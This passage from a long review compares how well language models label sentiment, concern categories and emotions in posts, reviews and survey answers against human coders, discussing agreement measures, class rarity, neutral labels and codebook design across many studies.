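A fairer comparison would be with a fourth expert whose labels didn't count towards the consensus. The study had no such expert, but the same calculation, fitted to the experts' actual agreement of 59%, suggests that one would match the consensus on about 69% of posts. Gemini's 65% is close to that, and its confidence interval (58% to 73%) includes 69%. The 69% estimate is rough and assumes that every post has one correct label, which is doubtful when the writer is both relieved and upset.

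### From 23.5% negative to 77.5%

The researchers then ran Gemini on the 400 posts in their collection that were not in the reference set. It labelled 310 of them (77.5%) negative, whereas the experts' consensus was negative for only 23.5% of the reference posts. The two shares should have been similar, because the reference posts were a stratified random sample of the same collection.

Gemini's errors on the test set are too few to explain the gap. The whole reference set has 47 negative posts. Even if all 47 had been in the test set, and all 52 of Gemini's errors had been false "negative" labels, it would have labelled only 99 of the 150 test posts (66%) negative. The true figure must be lower, so Gemini used "negative" for a larger share of the 400 posts than of the test posts.

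In a later check, Rashid and colleagues sampled another 150 posts from outside the reference set, discarded 44 as off topic and had the same experts label the remaining 106 in the same way. The experts' consensus was negative for 58 posts (55%). Gemini labelled 85 negative (80%), including 56 of those 58, so 29 of its 34 errors on this sample were posts it wrongly labelled negative.

About 25 points of the gap therefore look like overcounting by Gemini. The other 30 or so come from a rise in the experts' own share of negative posts, which more than doubled. Discarding off-topic posts can't fully explain that rise, because even if none of the 44 discarded posts was negative, 39% of the 150 would have been. Without written definitions, the experts may have become quicker to call a post negative, but that wouldn't change Gemini's labels. Most likely, the later posts really were more negative,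 or Gemini received them in a different form. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it warns readers not to treat the 77.5% as an estimate of the share of posts that are negative.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, agreed with Gemini on 92.3% of the 400 posts. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because GPT-OSS also labelled too many of the 106 posts negative (82). On a sample of 1,500 replies to the posts, the two models agreed only 46.3% of the time (kappa 0.102). Replies are short and often make sense only next to the post they answer. No expert labelled the replies, so nobody knows which model was more accurate, and the test on posts is weak evidence of how accurate either model is on replies.

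### Closer matches on plainer texts

The same Gemini model did far better on hotel reviews. Djouvas, Andreou and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Contingent Polarity Bias in Large Language Model Annotation*, compared three models with a human expert on about 23,000 sentences from Booking.com. For Gemini-3-Flash, kappa was 0.940 for positive against everything else and 0.935 for negative. Alibaba's Qwen-3 scored about 0.91 on both, and ChatGPT-5 scored 0.707 and 0.555. Guests usually make it plain whether they liked something, and a single sentence leaves less room for conflicting feelings than a long personal post. Only one person supplied the human labels, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

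In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures* (Farez Ochoa, Mah and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 1,299 comments on TikTok videos using written definitions of three sentiment labels, and agreed on 94% of them (kappa 0.898). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT, given the same definitions, agreed with each other on only 71% (kappa 0.526).

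The researchers then compared both models with the human labels on the 1,222 comments where the two people had agreed. Claude matched about 86% of the labels (kappa 0.749) and ChatGPT about 78% (kappa 0.649). Both models fell clearly short of a second human coder, even though the researchers had removed the comments that people found hard.

Claude's kappa on the TikTok comments is much higher than Gemini's on the pregnancy posts, but Claude looks worse relative to human agreement, because human agreement differed more between the two studies than the models' kappas did. Short comments and written definitions probably both helped the TikTok coders agree, but these two studies don't show how much each contributed.

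Models and people can also look equally good on texts written to be clear. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics, and eight model set-ups from 2024 to rate 25 sentences from strongly negative to strongly positive. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 within each group. The sentences included "I hate everything about this product" and covered the full range from hatred to delight, which makes a high alpha much easier to reach.

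Those two alphas measure agreement within each group, not between the models and the people. To compare the two groups, the researchers used average ratings, which were 3.19 for people and 3.22 for models. But a model that rated every negative sentence positive and every positive one negative could have nearly the same average as the people. Comparing the ratings sentence by sentence would have been a better test.

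*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 900 Persian texts from Instagram, 300 for each label. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, had a macro-F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored within about one point of Gemini, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Some of the apparent errors in the Persian test are probably mistakes in the reference labels. A native speaker checked 150 texts from the source dataset and judged 136 of the labels (91%) correct. If the test set's labels are equally accurate, Gemini's 80% accuracy against the published labels could correspond to a true accuracy of about 71% to 89%, depending on how many of the wrong labels it matched. The 80% also isn't comparable with Gemini-3-Flash's weighted F1 of 0.662 on the pregnancy posts,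 because the Persian test has balanced classes.

Newer models have matched specialised classifiers in at least one less widely used language. In *NEPSEE* (October 2026), a benchmark of Nepali sentences, the best commercial models were given no training examples and did as well as the best fine-tuned classifiers with three sentiment labels. On a five-point scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat all of those classifiers, which had seen few examples of extreme sentiment in training.

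Agreement tends to be lower when sentiment is coded with more than three labels. *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook of themes such as public support for nurses and the toll of care work. Two researchers who coded 31 articles reached an alpha of 0.703. GPT-5 reached an alpha of 0.487 against one of those researchers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.507. The models applied 181 and 183 codes, compared with 138 in the researchers' coding. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the two researchers had written the codebook together and knew what they meant by it.

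### The neutral boundary

Models seldom mistake praise for complaint. Most of their disagreements with people are about whether a text expresses any feeling at all. Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, compared GPT-4o with crowd workers on about 150,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews:

| Crowd workers' label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
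|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 | 7,203 | 230 |
| Neutral | 14,408 | 39,082 | 3,990 |
| Positive | 2,505 | 15,601 | 31,661 |

GPT-4o matched the crowd label 71% of the time. In 94% of the roughly 44,000 mismatches, either GPT-4o or the crowd chose "neutral", and only 2,735 mismatches were between positive and negative.

The way the researchers defined "neutral" explains part of this. At least three workers scored each phrase on a 25-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.4 and up to 0.6 as neutral, so a phrase that averaged 0.59 was neutral and one that averaged 0.61 was positive. A phrase that one worker rated very positive and another very negative could also end up neutral.

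In the hotel reviews, Gemini-3-Flash's kappa was 0.403 for "neutral" and more than 0.93 for the other two labels. The human expert labelled just 3.4% of sentences neutral. For a class that rare, a kappa of 0.403 means that when either the expert or Gemini called a sentence neutral, the other did so only about four times in ten.

Human coders also have trouble with neutral sentences. The two annotators for *NEPSEE* rarely disagreed about whether a sentence was positive or negative, but they often disagreed about whether it was neutral. The benchmark leaves out the 1,704 sentences on which they disagreed about polarity, so it barely tests whether a model can tell neutral sentences from positive ones.

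"Neutral" is hard partly because it covers several kinds of text: plain facts, questions, weak opinions, and praise and criticism in equal measure. In software feedback, it also covers suggestions. In *Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App "Koronavilkku"*, a study of a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, Meta's Llama matched one reviewer on 63 of 100 responses (kappa 0.486). It handled positive and negative feedback well but labelled many neutral responses "not understandable feedback". Most of these suggested features or policies without giving a clear opinion of the current version, or came from people who had nothing to add.

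A codebook can settle many of these cases in advance, for example by making a feature request neutral unless the writer complains that the feature is missing. The prompt for the pregnancy posts had no such rules and didn't define the three labels, so Gemini, like the experts, had no guidance on whether to label a worried question negative.

### Mixed feelings, context and sarcasm

Messerschmidt and colleagues sorted 457 reversals between positive and negative, the rarer and more serious errors, by what seemed to have caused the disagreement. They included all 230 phrases that GPT-4o called positive and the crowd called negative, and the 227 of the 2,505 reversals in the other direction that the crowd had scored most positively.

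The largest named group was 72 phrases that combined positive and negative wording, as in "an undeniably worthy and devastating experience". The labeller has to decide which word counts for more. Another 67 depended on outside knowledge, such as a director's earlier work, and 49 recommended a film only to certain viewers, such as children. Sarcasm accounted for 30, or 7%. Another 103 didn't fit any group.

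In some phrases, the reviewer praised something other than the film. GPT-4o labelled "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" positive, presumably because of the word "fun". A model can make the same mistake when a user praises a competitor's app. GPT-4o also labelled "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" negative, although the reviewer was praising a film about a grim subject. A model that mistakes a grim subject for a negative opinion will overcount negative texts wherever people discuss illness, war or money troubles.

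The prompt's instruction to ignore any context outside the text may have caused some of these errors, since the researchers classed 175 of the 457 disagreements as failures to use context. Many of the phrases were also fragments. For example, "Going to win any academy awards" seems to have followed "isn't" in the full sentence. The crowd read the words literally and scored them positive, while GPT-4o answered "negative", probably because it recognised the usual expression.

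The two researchers who read the phrases sided with GPT-4o over the crowd in 44% of cases. They preferred its answer 71% of the time when it had labelled a phrase positive and the crowd had labelled it negative, but only 18% of the time when the labels were reversed. Their choice of phrases probably exaggerates this difference, because the positive crowd scores were all strong, while many of the negative ones were close to neutral.

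Sarcasm is hard for people as well. Bojić and colleagues had their 33 annotators and the models rate another 25 sentences for sarcasm, and alpha was 0.25 in both groups. One of the sentences was "You've really outdone yourself this time", and a reader can't tell whether it is sincere or sarcastic without knowing what the person had done. Uneven ratings probably lowered the models' alpha too. Llama 3.1, for example, rated almost all the sentences close to 4 out of 5, although the researchers had written them to range from literal to openly sarcastic.

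### Models lean in different directions

A model's errors often favour one label. This table compares the share of texts that people and models labelled negative and neutral. The Persian figures are calculated from Gemini's rounded precision and recall.

| Texts | Model | Negative: people | Negative: model | Neutral: people | Neutral: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | ChatGPT-5 | 45% | 29% | 3% | 26% |
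| TikTok comments | ChatGPT | 9% | 21% | 39% | 31% |
| TikTok comments | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 7% | 39% | 35% |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o | 29% | 35% | 38% | 41% |
| Persian posts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 29% | 33% | 34% |
| Pregnancy posts (later sample) | Gemini-3-Flash | 55% | 80% | not reported | not reported |

ChatGPT leaned towards neutral on the hotel reviews and towards negative on the TikTok comments. Gemini-3-Flash heavily overcounted negative pregnancy posts, but on the hotel reviews its sentiment shares were mostly within three percentage points of the expert's. The leaning therefore depends on the texts and instructions as well as the model, so a team can't assume that a leaning found in one project will hold in the next.

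A model's leaning towards one category can make most of its labels in that category wrong. ChatGPT-5 labelled about 5,900 hotel sentences neutral, while the human expert labelled about 800 that way, so at least 86% of the model's neutral labels were on sentences the expert considered positive or negative. The leaning was stronger on 199 artificial reviews written by an earlier version of ChatGPT, of which ChatGPT-5 labelled 69% neutral, compared with 1.5% for human annotators.

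Djouvas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 gives noncommittal labels when the evidence is mixed, and they attribute this to OpenAI's training. This explanation is plausible, but their results can't confirm it because they compared finished products and had no access to the training.

The codebook's wording could explain some of ChatGPT's extra negative labels on the TikTok comments. It defines "negative" comments as expressing unfavourable emotions, and adds that they imply the viewer wants the creator to stop posting similar videos. This mixes tone with stance, and a comment such as "I cried every night after mine" is negative only in tone. Farez Ochoa and colleagues don't report which comments ChatGPT got wrong, so this explanation is a guess.

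Leanings also affect judgements of stance, or which side of an issue a writer takes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small open-weight models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it according to human labels. With a neutral prompt, Mistral and Qwen each put the share at 43.9%, and Zephyr put it at 27.9%. Anyone relying on Zephyr would have concluded that opponents were a minority. Under all four prompts in the study, all three models labelled as "none" some tweets that humans had labelled "against". Researchers can sometimes correct such a share using a model's known error rates, if those rates also hold for the new texts.

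Two language models may share a bias, as Gemini and GPT-OSS did on the pregnancy posts, so checking one against the other can miss it. A different kind of model can be a more useful check. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested three large language models and a smaller classifier, mDeBERTa, on product reviews in two languages. The best single model was right on 96 to 97% of reviews, but only about 24% of the errors overlapped between mDeBERTa and any of the language models. On 98% of reviews, at least one of the models was right. A team would have to know which model to believe each time to reach that figure, but it can have a person read the reviews on which the two kinds of model disagree.

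## Are concern categories harder for models than sentiment?

Models usually score lower on concern categories than on sentiment, often because of how people define the categories and how rarely they apply. Scores were low on posts from a Reddit forum about cochlear implants, surgically implanted devices that let many deaf people perceive sound. For *Patient Experiences in the Cochlear Implant Reddit Community*, Habib, Depala and colleagues sorted 996 posts from the forum into 24 categories, such as financial concerns, device troubleshooting and postsurgical complications. A post could have several labels. They then gave three models from 2025 the text of the posts and the human codebook, but no worked examples. The people took 52 hours in total to label the posts, while each model took less than 20 minutes.

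| Labeller | Labels assigned | Agreement with people | Kappa | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | about 3,450 | 84.8% | 0.35 | 46.7% | 90.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2,540 | 86.3% | 0.34 | 38.0% | 93.4% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 4,320 | 80.3% | 0.25 | 43.7% | 85.7% | 30.9% |
| A program that assigns nothing | 0 | 87.2% | 0 | 0% | 100% | undefined |

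The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that answers "no" to every category for every post. With 996 posts and 24 categories, a labeller makes 23,904 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers' category counts add up to 3,062 labels, so "no" is the correct answer to the other 20,842 decisions. The program would therefore agree with the researchers on 87.2% of decisions, more than any of the three models did.

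Despite scoring 86.3%, Gemini missed about 1,900 of the researchers' 3,062 labels, and more than half of the labels it assigned did not match theirs. Only Gemini assigned too few labels overall, although Habib and colleagues write that all three models tended to do so. The published rates imply that o3 assigned about 13% more labels than the researchers and Claude about 41% more. Both missed many labels and added many wrong ones.

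Habib and colleagues consider the models useful for exploring a collection and for detecting new topics early. Exploration seems reasonable, because a person can discard the wrong examples. Early detection is more doubtful, because even the best of the three models misses more than half of the labels.

### The human score and the picture categories

Habib and colleagues contrast the models' kappas with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 among the human coders. Six researchers developed the codebook on two batches of 20 posts, then split into three pairs to label the rest. The members of each pair worked separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after those discussions.

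If the 0.97 agreement covers all the yes-or-no decisions and was measured before the discussions, two coders differed on only about one decision in every six posts. That would be very consistent for a codebook with separate categories for "general discussion" and general medical questions. If the agreement was measured after the discussions, it isn't a fair benchmark for the models.

The codebook also had two categories, for posts with pictures and posts with videos, that the models had no good way to judge because they received only text. The researchers used these categories only 50 times. Even if Gemini missed all 50, leaving them out would raise its recall only from 38.0% to 38.6%.

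Many of the 24 categories don't describe concerns. About 57% of the human labels belong to the group "community engagement and support", which mostly records what the writer is doing, such as asking for advice or offering tips. The published scores pool all 24 categories, so they don't show how well the models recognised actual worries. Habib and colleagues do report that the models underused vague categories such as "general discussion" more than specific ones such as "financial concerns". They suggest that better category descriptions, with good and bad examples, might have helped.

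### Both tasks on the same texts

The cochlear-implant study has no sentiment labels, and the study of posts about weight in pregnancy has no concern labels. Comparing their scores can't separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of the texts. A fair comparison needs both kinds of label on the same texts.

*Decoding User Concerns in AI Health Chatbots* (Hassan, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labels with human labels on 1,100 app reviews. Two people labelled each review's sentiment and whether it raised a privacy or security concern, another concern or none. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, then labelled the same reviews with 96% accuracy for sentiment and 89% for concerns.

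The gap is wider than it looks from those two figures. People had labelled about 84% of the reviews positive and 86% "no concern", so always giving the most common label would score well on both tasks. Gemini made about three-quarters fewer mistakes than that baseline on sentiment, but only about a fifth fewer on concerns. The two human coders agreed only slightly less on concerns (kappa 0.66) than on sentiment (0.71), so ambiguous reviews probably don't account for the whole gap.

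Only seven of the 1,100 reviews raised a privacy or security concern. Gemini found four of them, which is consistent with a true recall from about 25% to 84%. BART-MNLI, the older model that Lee and colleagues used to check their Reddit sample, found all seven but flagged about 220 reviews, a precision of 3.2%. Hassan and colleagues call this impractical for larger collections. A company that needs to catch every report of a data leak might still choose to read the flagged fifth of its reviews.

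The prompt named the three concern labels but didn't define them. Gemini put some reviews that mentioned loneliness under privacy, and the researchers propose adding a definition. A definition would have helped with the human labelling too. In one review that the researchers labelled as a privacy concern, the user was annoyed at having to accept the terms and enter basic health information every time. The user wanted the app to remember those choices, which another coder might reasonably call a complaint about convenience. With only seven cases, one such decision changes recall by several percentage points.

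Two other comparisons had opposite results. In one, *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback*, Khanbhai, Carenzo and colleagues (2025) tested an older kind of classifier on patient comments from nine English health care organisations. The human coders' agreement and the classifier's accuracy were both mostly higher for sentiment than for the ten themes.

*Comparing human vs. machine-assisted analysis to develop a new approach* (Martin, Beecham and colleagues, 2026) found sentiment harder than themes for Caplena, a commercial text-analysis tool. On 5,196 survey answers from anaesthetists about cardiac arrests around the time of surgery, the tool's kappa with the human labels was 0.72 for themes and 0.65 for sentiment. It missed themes that the anaesthetists only implied, but it also labelled too many answers neutral. It had no equivalent of the human coders'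 fourth sentiment label, "ambiguous", which they had added for answers such as one that praised the team but described a stressful lack of protocols. The tool had also learned from human corrections to about a tenth of the answers, an advantage that a prompted model wouldn't normally have.

Other studies cover both tasks but score them differently, so the results for the two tasks can't be compared. *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models* reports kappa for sentiment and accuracy for themes. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* scores the themes a model produced for whole datasets rather than its label for each text, and 13 of the 20 themes closely matched the human ones. None of these studies scores a current model on both tasks with the same measure, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

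### How much of the difficulty is rarity?

Models also score low on emotions, so low scores are not limited to concerns. Emotions help separate the possible causes because they are feelings, like sentiment, but some are as rare as many concerns. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) tested ten prompted models on sentences that people had labelled with eight emotions or "neutral". Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest macro-F1, 0.642, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.577 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.544.

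Gemini scored best when given the human coders' guidelines and up to five labelled examples of each emotion. Without examples, its macro-F1 was 0.605. The table shows its results for each label. The fifth column estimates its F1 if the label were as common as joy and Gemini's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. The last column gives the average score of individual human coders in *What About Emotions?* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study that produced the labels.

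| Label | Sentences | Gemini: recall | Gemini: F1 | Gemini: F1 if as common as joy | Individual human coders: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 371 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Sadness | 303 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Anticipation | 181 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Trust | 152 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Neutral | 88 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Surprise | 54 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
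| Disgust | 50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Anger | 27 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Fear | 24 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Rarity explains all of the difference in score between anger and joy. Gemini recognises angry sentences nearly as reliably as joyful ones, and their rarity lowers only its precision. Rarity also explains most of the low score for disgust but little of the low score for surprise, which would rise only to 0.38 without the effect of rarity.

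Anger and fear have very few sentences, so their scores are uncertain. Still, recall is higher for anger than for surprise, even though surprise is twice as common, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Rough 95% intervals for recall are 0.54 to 0.88 for anger and 0.14 to 0.38 for surprise.

The likely reason is that people often state anger and only imply surprise. The guidelines reserve anger for insults, hate and extremely negative wording, as in "I hate telegram". Surprise covers unexpected problems, and writers seldom say what they expected. For example, one remark said that an app had no video calling option. The human coders labelled it surprise, while a fine-tuned classifier labelled it sadness. It could also be a plain complaint or a request.

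Surprise was also the hardest label for the human coders, but on average they each found 75% of the sentences with that label, while Gemini found 24%. The human figures are somewhat too high because each coder's own vote helped decide the final labels.

Newer models have improved more on anger than on surprise. In *What About Emotions?*, the combined answers of GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.45 for anger and 0.29 for surprise. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 0.63 for anger and 0.30 for surprise, although the two tests used somewhat different prompts and scoring. If the same holds for concerns, better models will help most with complaints that people state openly.

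Rarity causes a further problem when researchers train a classifier, because the classifier has few examples of the rare class to learn from. After Motger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, the small model in several earlier comparisons, on the human labels, it never predicted anger, fear or surprise. It mostly labelled sentences that human coders had assigned to those classes as sadness alone.

Motger and colleagues then added 100 artificial reviews per label, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and weighted mistakes on rare emotions more heavily in training. F1 rose to 0.50 for anger, 0.41 for fear and 0.35 for surprise, but almost no change occurred for joy. RoBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 0.387 to 0.591, not far below Gemini's, and RoBERTa labels a sentence about a thousand times faster than Gemini. Synthetic examples could therefore be a cheap way to improve the detection of rare concerns, provided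 that people test the classifier on real texts, as this study did.

### Too many categories, or categories that overlap?

Concern schemes often have many more categories than sentiment schemes. Abedini and Heydarnoori (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Classifying App Users' Feedback*, tested whether fewer categories would help. They took eight sets of app-store reviews, forum posts and posts from X that other researchers had labelled, and reduced each set's categories to three: bug report, feature request and other. Four older models, including GPT-4o, labelled the texts with both the original and the reduced categories.

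The largest gain was on reviews of seven apps, which were originally sorted into eight categories. The models' average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.83 for the categories kept in the new scheme. But the new scheme dropped two categories, "complaint" and "feature shortcoming", and the researchers removed texts that belonged only to dropped categories. Part of the gain probably came from removing these texts, which were among the hardest to label. Under the old scheme, models had labelled 27% of the "feature shortcoming" texts as complaints and 18% as bug reports.

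Two of the datasets already used the same three categories, so only the definitions in the prompt changed. Average F1 was almost unchanged on one (0.782 to 0.783) and fell slightly on the other (0.765 to 0.746). Rewriting definitions seems to make little difference when they are already clear and the scheme is simple.

Even with three categories, average F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.85 across the eight datasets. Some of that range reflects how the original coders applied their labels. When all four models gave a review the same label, their F1 against the human labels was between 0.89 and 0.94 on three sets of app-store reviews, but only 0.56 on the fourth. Abedini and Heydarnoori attribute the low figure to that dataset's labelling policy. If they are right, better models would still score lower on that dataset unless they were given the policy.

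Overlap between categories looks like a bigger problem than the number of categories. In the same study, models labelled 27% of the "feature strength" texts as "praise". A review that says a feature works well is usually both, so a person who had to choose one label would also need a rule for choosing.

A program can score highly on a scheme with many well-separated categories. In their study of praise from hospital patients, He, Cao and colleagues also labelled the care practices that patients mentioned, using 13 categories and allowing several per comment. Their program had a weighted macro-F1 of 0.94 and a micro-F1 of 0.96. For comparison, the cochlear-implant results imply a micro-F1 of 0.42 for Gemini and 0.44 for o3.

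The two human coders in the hospital study also agreed closely, with kappas between 0.83 and 0.99 per category. The lowest F1 scores were 0.83 for "timely effort" and 0.84 for "navigation and guidance". The researchers had refined their codebook beforehand, but short comments of praise are also probably easier to label than Reddit posts asking for medical advice, so the difference between the studies can't be attributed to the codebook alone. Still, the hospital study shows that high scores are possible with a dozen categories.

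### Several labels, or only the main one

The cochlear-implant researchers assigned about three labels to each post, and Gemini assigned about two and a half. The difference probably contributed to Gemini's low recall, but scores were also low in the emotion study, where 86% of the sentences had only one label.

Labelling only the main topic is still difficult, because the labeller has to decide which topic matters most. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, had three language models each choose a primary topic for every post. All three chose the same topic for 49% of posts, and each chose a different one for 10%.

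One of the researchers also labelled 125 posts without seeing the models' answers. These labels matched the models' about 87% of the time across the study's three types of label. The sample deliberately included many posts on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary posts may be higher. Primary topic had the most disagreement, which the researchers attribute to the need to judge the post as a whole.

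Some posts are hard for anyone to categorise. When Nakamura and colleagues had subject-matter experts label a few of their political texts, the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where language models had agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models had not. A team could find weak spots in its codebook by running several models on a sample and having people discuss the texts on which the models disagree.

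### Can sentiment stand in for concerns?

Since models often label sentiment well, a company could skip concern categories and just read the reviews a model labels negative. The health-chatbot reviews offer some support for this. People labelled 133 of the 1,100 reviews negative, and these included six of the seven privacy concerns. The seventh was in a positive review. Reading all 133 would still have found more privacy concerns than Gemini's concern label did.

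The shortcut works less well for other concerns. People found a concern in 151 reviews, so at least 18 of those weren't negative. The company also can't learn what the problem is from a negative label, so someone still has to read each review.

Inferring concerns from sentiment is harder in customer support, because people often describe problems politely. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, used GPT-5.4 to label 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Separate prompts asked for the customer's tone, their estimated satisfaction from 1 to 5, and whether they had reported a specific problem. Potteiger works at Dimension Labs, which sells the platform used for the labelling and so has a commercial interest in showing that sentiment analysis isn't enough.

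Customers rated 3,911 of the conversations, and 355 of those ratings were low (3 or below out of 5). The table shows how well two of the labels identified the low-rated conversations.

| Measure | Negative tone | Low estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Conversations flagged | about 370 | about 215 |
| Low ratings found | about 107 | about 110 |
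| Matthews correlation | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 91% |

The satisfaction estimate raised far fewer false alarms, which would save a lot of time for a team that reads every flagged conversation. But both labels missed about 70% of the unhappy customers. The estimate was 91% accurate, which is no better than predicting a favourable rating every time, since 91% of the ratings were favourable.

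The comparison favours the satisfaction estimate because the prompt asked for nearly the same thing that customers had rated. It's good evidence for asking a model directly about what a company wants to know, but weak evidence that tone is useless for other purposes. Customers who leave ratings may also differ from the 94% who don't, as Potteiger acknowledges.

Some of the misses show why tone is a poor guide to whether support worked. One customer asked why there was no simpler way to make a refund, called the process "too convoluted" and gave the lowest rating. GPT-5.4 labelled the tone neutral and estimated satisfaction at 4 out of 5. Another customer calmly said they had given up looking for a page, and also gave the lowest rating. A reader could arguably tell from the second customer's words, though not from their tone, that support had failed.

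Tone was an even weaker guide to whether the customer had reported a problem. GPT-5.4 flagged a problem in about 53,900 conversations and labelled the tone negative in only 13,485 of them. A company that read only the negative conversations would have missed three-quarters of the flagged problems.

That figure depends on a flag that nobody checked against human labels, and the flag seems broad. It marked 76% of all conversations, including one where a satisfied customer asked how to delete a duplicate campaign and where to find a QR code. Some companies would count those as problems with the product's design, and others would call them ordinary questions. Under a narrower definition, a larger share of the problems might be in negative conversations.

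The flag also barely predicted customers' ratings of the service. Among customers with high estimated satisfaction, the average rating was 4.65 when GPT-5.4 had flagged a problem and 4.57 when it hadn't. Many of the flagged customers presumably had a problem that the support staff solved. A company that wants to fix recurring faults needs to count those conversations, which neither a sentiment label nor a satisfaction score would single out. Before relying on the count, it should have people label a random sample from each tone group, including conversations that the model didn't flag.

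## When can a model's label stand in for a trained coder's?

People who label the same texts don't agree perfectly, so a fair test of a model is whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. If it does, replacing one coder with the model should reduce agreement no more than replacing that coder with another person. The result depends heavily on who the people are, because a model that does as well as hurried crowd workers may still do much worse than a trained team.

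### Fourteen studies, labelled again

Nakamura and colleagues ran this test on their 14 political science tasks. Thirteen models, from the small Mistral 7B of 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same 100 texts per task, using the same codebooks, as the three doctoral students who wrote the paper.

On the seven tasks where the students agreed more with each other, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61. For every model except Mistral 7B, average alpha with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them was 0.29 to 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues call careful people and recent models "observationally equivalent" and see little reason to prefer human labels on quality alone.

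That conclusion fits the best models better than the rest, since 0.47 is well below 0.61. Matching the students is also a weak standard on tasks where their labels were less reliable. When they judged whether texts used emotive rhetoric, any two of them agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The models also tended to disagree with a student on the same texts that divided the students. The researchers set one student aside and measured how often the models matched that student's label. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched it about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed and 66% when they split. With yes-or-no labels, if two students split, the third one's label is always the majority label, so the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that divided the students. One student in three was in the minority on each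 of those texts, which means the students also sided with the majority two-thirds of the time, and the models behaved much as another person might have.

Texts can divide both people and models because the codebook leaves both labels defensible, or because one label is right but hard to see, as with subtle sarcasm. Nakamura and colleagues favour the first explanation and tested it on a task about an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases, and the students and models then relabelled the same texts. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students.

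Some of the students' gain may have come from writing the new rules themselves and seeing the texts a second time. The models had only the written rules, so their closer match with the students suggests that the wording accounted for much of the improvement. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the more detailed codebook.

The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. Like the students, the workers disagreed more on the texts where the models had agreed least, but they consistently agreed with the students less than the models did.

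None of this shows that a model can replace a trained coder, because the students were untrained. They used codebooks they had drafted from descriptions in published articles, with help from GPT-5.5. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree better, as happened with the codebook for statements about European summits. A model that only matched untrained coders could therefore be far less accurate than a trained team.

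### Where people agree and models do not

Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, got a much worse result from descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures. Pairs of expert coders independently judged 567 excerpts on six features, such as whether people sang or danced in unison. Their average kappa was 0.57. Seven language models labelled the same features, and the average kappa between two models was only 0.23.

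The average kappa of 0.23 understates how well most of the models agreed with each other. One of the seven, Llama 3.2, is a very small model that answered "present" nearly every time, and a labeller that does this has a kappa near 0 with any other. If its six pairings with the other models all scored 0, the remaining 15 pairings averaged about 0.32. Another model, Perplexity Sonar, received the name of the ritual and details of the book but not the excerpt.

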